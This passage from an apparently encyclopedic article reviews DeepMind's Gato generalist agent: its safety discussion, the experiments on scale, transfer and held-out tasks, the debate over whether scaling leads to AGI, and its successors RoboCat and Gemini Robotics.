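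The last proposal was retrieval, in which a model looks up stored information before it produces an output. DeepMind's researchers favoured it because it had made language models perform better and their outputs easier to interpret. They applied none of these remedies to Gato. They conceded that generalist systems could still do harm because of unforeseen circumstances or limited oversight, even after technical progress on alignment.

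According to Clark in *Import AI 407*, DeepMind published a paper of more than 100 pages on AGI safety in April 2025, which divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks. The Gato texts mention misuse and malfunction in a few words each, and discuss misalignment mainly in the short passage on AGI safety.

### No users, no immediate impact

DeepMind's researchers expected "no immediate societal impact" from Gato because they were not deploying it to any users. This is reasonable for direct harm, since an undeployed model cannot insult users and its robot can injure only laboratory staff.

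The argument from non-deployment does not cover the effects of publishing the method. DeepMind built RoboCat on Gato within about a year, and again said it expected no immediate impact because the model was for research only. RoboCat also generated some of its own training data, which its developers recognised as a further challenge for AGI safety. Google DeepMind now lets outside testers apply to use its Gemini Robotics models. It tells them that it has not tested the models on every make of robot and that they are responsible for using them safely. The argument was sound for Gato in 2022, but it does not apply to these models.

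Outside readers noticed how short the safety text was. Nora Belrose, Frances Lorenz and Jon Menaster summarized the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute two weeks after its release, in a piece also titled *A Generalist Agent*. They were still concerned about harmful output, because DeepMind had discussed no mitigations beyond the filter and the robot safety measures. They also pointed out, as DeepMind had not, that US agencies generally regulate AI by sector, so it may be unclear which of them is responsible for a system that works in many sectors.

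*DeepMindGato*, a student's ethics assessment from July 2022, likewise calls the paper's ethics discussion small, and adds concerns about energy use and the power of a company that leads in AI. The energy concern applies less to Gato than to the largest models of the time. Belrose, Lorenz and Menaster cite an estimate by Lennart Heim that training Gato would cost about $50,000 on Google's cloud service, compared with more than $11 million for PaLM, a Google language model from the same year. The concern about corporate power is stronger, since DeepMind wrote the safety text, chose the tests and did not release the model. Google has since opened some of its models to outside scrutiny. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a recent general-purpose model, includes a section on independent external safety testing.

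## Whether Gato was a step toward general AI

*A Generalist Agent* concludes that by scaling up Gato and refining the same basic approach, "we can build a useful general-purpose agent". This is a weaker prediction than one of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. It rests on the hypotheses that one network can become competent at many tasks and that it can then learn further tasks from little extra data. Gato's headline scores are relevant to the first hypothesis. The second matters more for AGI, because nobody can train a system in advance on every task it will face.

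Nando de Freitas, who oversaw the project, went much further on Twitter on 14 May 2022, two days after the release. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote, in a thread that The Next Web reproduced in full. In the same thread, he said models still needed to be bigger, safer, more efficient and faster at producing output, with smarter memory, more kinds of data and "innovative data". He argued that solving these "scaling challenges" would deliver AGI. He gave S4, a network design for handling very long sequences, as an example of the research required, and dismissed "philosophy about symbols", a dig at the view, associated with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, that AI also needs explicit symbols and rules.

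"Scale" in this sense includes several open research problems, some of which were known weaknesses of Gato, such as its short memory. This makes the thread more reasonable than its slogan but harder to disprove, since a breakthrough in memory or data would count as a success for scaling. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus named the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but admitted that the name was not entirely fair, because de Freitas knew that size alone would not be enough.

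The press mostly reported the slogan. The Independent ran a headline that DeepMind was on the verge of human-level AI, although the article itself, *‘The Game is Over’* (Cuthbertson, 2022), also quotes de Freitas's answers to other researchers. Asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a person cannot tell the machine from a human, he replied, "Far still." He called safety "probably the biggest challenge we face". Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, two of his co-authors, would not make a forecast when a reporter asked them for the MIT Technology Review article *The hype around DeepMind’s new AI model misses what’s actually cool* (2022). Kay compared it to predicting the stock market, and Reed said it was very hard to predict but "hopefully we get there someday".

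### Three sizes of model

*A Generalist Agent* tests the effect of scale by comparing three versions of the network, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, the largest of which is Gato itself. For each version, the team averaged the expert scores within each domain and then across domains, so the 254 levels of DeepMind Lab together counted no more than the puzzle game Sokoban. When trained on the same amount of data, the larger versions did clearly better.

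Three model sizes spanning a factor of 15 are weak evidence for predicting how much larger models would perform. GPT-3 was already about 150 times Gato's size. The test also covered only tasks from the training data, where the networks were imitating experts. The rising average score therefore shows that a larger network copies its experts more faithfully, but gives little evidence of whether it could handle something no expert had shown it.

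A second experiment is more informative because it measured learning. The team fine-tuned all three versions on simulated block stacking with shapes that were missing from the original training data. The smallest version did clearly worse than the others, and the larger ones generally needed fewer demonstrations, although the middle version overfitted and its performance dropped when it had only one. The full-size Gato matched the expert after 10 demonstrations and beat it after 100 or 1,000, before slipping slightly at 5,000. The comparison favored Gato because its new demonstrations showed the shapes used in the test, while the expert had learned to stack other shapes.

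### Four tasks held out of training

To test whether broad training helps with new tasks, DeepMind removed all data for four tasks, each from a different domain, and later fine-tuned the network on a limited number of demonstrations of each. The researchers used the 364-million-parameter version to save computing power. They compared networks pretrained on all the remaining data, only on data from the same domain, only on text and images, and not at all.

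| Held-out task | Everything | Same domain only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | Second best | No benefit over no pretraining |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Best result, by a small margin | Second best | Worse than no pretraining |
| Foraging for apples in a 3D world | No gain over same domain | Close to the maximum reward | Better than no pretraining |
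| Atari boxing | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining |

Most of the benefit came from related tasks. But in the first two rows, the network trained on everything beat the one trained only on the same domain, so data from other domains helped somewhat. The apple task also hints at transfer between dissimilar domains, because training on photographs and text helped a network that had never controlled anything. DeepMind attributes this to DeepMind Lab's simulated images looking fairly natural.

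Pretraining seemed only to hinder learning in the Atari game boxing. The researchers suspected that the game looks too different from the rest of the data, and they cited earlier work that found transfer between Atari games difficult because visuals, controls and strategies all vary. But boxing was the only Atari game they held out, so the experiment can't show whether it is typical. Four tasks are also too few to show how often broad training helps.

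### Blue on green

The most striking result came from the blue-on-green stacking test, in which the fine-tuned Gato succeeded 60% of the time and the network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. The from-scratch network reliably moved towards the blue object and sometimes placed it on the green one, but the stack almost never held. A person recorded 500 demonstrations for the task in 2 hours and 45 minutes by steering the real arm with a 3D mouse, and the team added some simulated ones.

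This failure suggests that Gato benefited from its earlier training, which included about 387,000 simulated and 15,700 real episodes of the same kind of arm stacking blocks in the same workspace, with the same cameras. Gato could already grip an object, line it up and let go without knocking the stack over. Fine-tuning mainly had to teach it which colour went where, while the other network had to learn everything from a few hours of data.

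The gap between 60% and 0.5% is therefore strong evidence that training on one stacking task helped Gato with another, but not that training on Atari or conversation did. Testing that would have required a third network, pretrained only on the old stacking data. If that network had also reached about 60%, the other 600 or so tasks would have contributed nothing to the result.

### The cost of sharing one network

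DeepMind also trained a network of Gato's size on only the 51 standard Atari games. It beat the average human in 44 of them, compared with 23 for Gato. In the other seven games, the experts that supplied the recordings were below the human average, so this network did about as well as it could by imitation.

"A Generalist Agent" concludes that a bigger Gato might do better, which is plausible if the network was too small. Another possible cause is too little training on Atari games, which made up only 9.5% of Gato's training mix, but a rough calculation counts against it. Gato trained for a million steps on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 524 billion tokens. About 50 billion of those were Atari tokens, and the Atari dataset holds 1.26 billion, so Gato went through the recordings roughly 40 times. It still lost 21 games that the specialist won, which points to competition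 among tasks for the same weights.

Specialist training also worked better on Meta-World's simulated robot-arm tasks. A network with just 79 million parameters, trained on nothing else, averaged a 96.6% success rate over all 50 tasks. In 2022, then, a more general model was a less skilled one. DeepMind could have tested whether a larger Gato would close the gap by training one and leaving out the robot, so that speed did not matter.

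### A weak AGI?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, took the most generous view of these results. In an online discussion of the paper, another reader pointed to the 450 tasks on which Gato passed half of the expert score and asked whether it was fair to call this AGI. Kokotajlo said yes, and called it "sub-human-level AGI."

The claim that Gato was a step toward general AI is defensible if generality means breadth. According to MIT Technology Review, DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero could master Go, chess and shogi but had to forget one game before learning the next. Gato could perform hundreds of tasks with the same weights. On some of those tasks, however, the achievement is smaller than the score suggests. According to an appendix of *A Generalist Agent*, the "expert" for all 254 DeepMind Lab levels was a single agent trained on only 18 tasks. On most of those levels, a score of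 100% therefore means matching an agent that had never trained on them.

If generality means being able to learn something new, Gato falls well short. In the reporter's paraphrase, Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, said that doing many things at once is "a world apart" from adapting to tasks unlike those in training. He told the magazine that the field was still quite far from that kind of adaptation. He added that larger models would still lack lifelong learning, in which a system taught a fact once grasps its implications and uses them in every later decision. Gato could learn new tasks only when engineers collected demonstrations and retrained it, because a demonstration in the prompt was not enough.

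Some readers also objected that Gato merely mimics, since it does not internally evaluate possible actions before choosing one. Others replied that a network trained to predict the next token might learn to plan internally. That is possible in principle, but Gato was never trained to predict what it would observe after acting, and its results can be explained without planning.

### A games console or a compressed library?

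Tristan Greene, whose opinion piece had provoked de Freitas, compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games rather than a game that can be played 600 ways. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s astounding new ‘Gato’ AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022), Greene called it a set of narrow models "bundled neatly" and saw nothing in the paper that pointed towards AGI. The article also quotes the researcher Mike Cook, who said that switching between text and robot control is not so different from GPT-3 distinguishing English from Python code, and that Gato could not easily learn another ten or fifty tasks.

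The console comparison fits Atari well but the pole and the robot assembly less well, because games on a console never make one another easier to learn. Greene's forecast has held up less well than the comparison. He expected AGI to be decades or even centuries away, and in a later essay he guessed the early-to-mid 2100s, while allowing that DeepMind might prove him wrong.

Some machine-learning practitioners made the same argument more precisely. Gato learned most of its control skills from existing specialist agents, so perhaps it only compressed them into one network. They argued that a small program that chose among those specialists would do the same job, often better, and that anyone who wanted to teach a new task could fine-tune the most similar specialist instead of Gato.

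Gato's parameter count supports them. Its 1.18 billion parameters divided by 604 tasks gives about 2 million per task, and DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent used between one and two million for each game. Gato therefore had enough parameters for something like a separate small network for every task, with nothing shared between them, although its real internal structure is surely less tidy. Fitting all this into one network through ordinary training was still new. Only a few years earlier, researchers had needed special techniques to get one network to play all the Atari games passably.

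The reply to the compression argument is that Gato's training data did not always come from a specialist agent that someone could use instead. Gato learned to caption photographs from descriptions people had written. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, it copied a scripted program that had access to information Gato was not given. A human provided the blue-on-green stacking demonstrations.

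This partly answers the objection by explaining why imitation is useful, but a separate network for each task could imitate the same recordings. The case for one shared network depends on whether training on some tasks improves performance on others, and DeepMind had modest success with this in two of four cases. The paper lacks a direct comparison between fine-tuning Gato and fine-tuning the closest specialist with the same resources.

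### Marcus on reliability

Marcus was more concerned with whether Gato's skills were reliable than with how it stored them. In Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, he discussed three captions Gato produced for a photograph of a baseball pitcher. The first was correct, but the other two described players who were not in the picture. Marcus concluded that the system had no understanding of what the photograph showed and relied on statistical similarities to other images.

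Gato's captioning errors are weak evidence about the limits of scaling, because Gato was a small network trained mostly on control. Marcus also accused companies of publishing by press release and avoiding peer review, but the final version of the Gato paper went through a journal's peer review later the same year.

Others worried more about the excitement than about the system, and their concerns apply whether or not de Freitas was right. Emmanuel Kahembwe, an AI and robotics researcher, told MIT Technology Review that hype of this kind leaves other interesting topics underfunded. Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that pays for charitable AI projects, thought talk of AGI distracted people from problems AI could help with now.

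### After Gato

DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022 that the company was scaling Gato up. No larger Gato appeared in public, probably because varied control data was scarce. DeepMind had about 1.5 trillion tokens of control data, more than it used, but 1.1 trillion of those came from randomised versions of a few dozen simple simulated tasks. More data of that kind would have taught a larger network little.

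RoboCat, the 2023 agent built on Gato, narrowed the training to robots handling objects. It could learn to do a new task or control a new arm with 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, and its developers reported signs of transfer between tasks as they added more varied data. This fits Gato's own experiments, where related data helped most.

Unlike Gato, the Gemini Robotics models, which began in 2025, were built from a large model that had already learned from text and images. Google DeepMind trained that model, Gemini, to produce robot actions as well. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, an announcement on 10 November 2026, the company reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a test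 in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes.

These results support de Freitas's view on scale, at least in the broad sense of his thread. Systems with more computing power, longer memory and more kinds of data can now do physical tasks far beyond stacking three blocks. The results do not show how much of the gain came from size, because the data and training methods changed at the same time.

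The results are less favourable to Gato's training method, which was to pool recordings from hundreds of control tasks and add a little text. Its successors mostly learn from text and images first and train on control later. Andreas had argued for something close to this in 2022, when he said that robots needed to pick up common sense from text, such as which kitchen cabinet is likely to hold the tea bags. The idea that one network can take in words and images and output movements has lasted. Gato demonstrated it early, but is probably not the reason later systems work.

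Marcus has not changed his mind. Later in 2022 he described three ways scaling might fail: the world could run out of data, it could run out of computing power, or performance on some important tasks might not improve with size. His example of the third was understanding that "I wore gloves" means "no" when someone asks whether you left fingerprints, a task on which the best model then scored 80.6%. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI despite about half a trillion dollars of investment. About three and a half years after his first reply to de Freitas, he called the idea dead in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*.

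If "pure scaling" means only increasing size, its failure would not settle the argument, since de Freitas had asked for better memory and new data from the start. Marcus had warned in 2022 that, unless the field solved its reliability problems, investment would collapse and leave little beyond better translation, speech recognition and object recognition. Investment grew instead, as Marcus's own figure shows, and language models that can steer a humanoid go well beyond the uses he listed. His complaint about reliability has proved more accurate. In Artificial Analysis's test, the best model still failed in 39 of 100 episodes, and a robot that packs car parts fails in 4% of its attempts.
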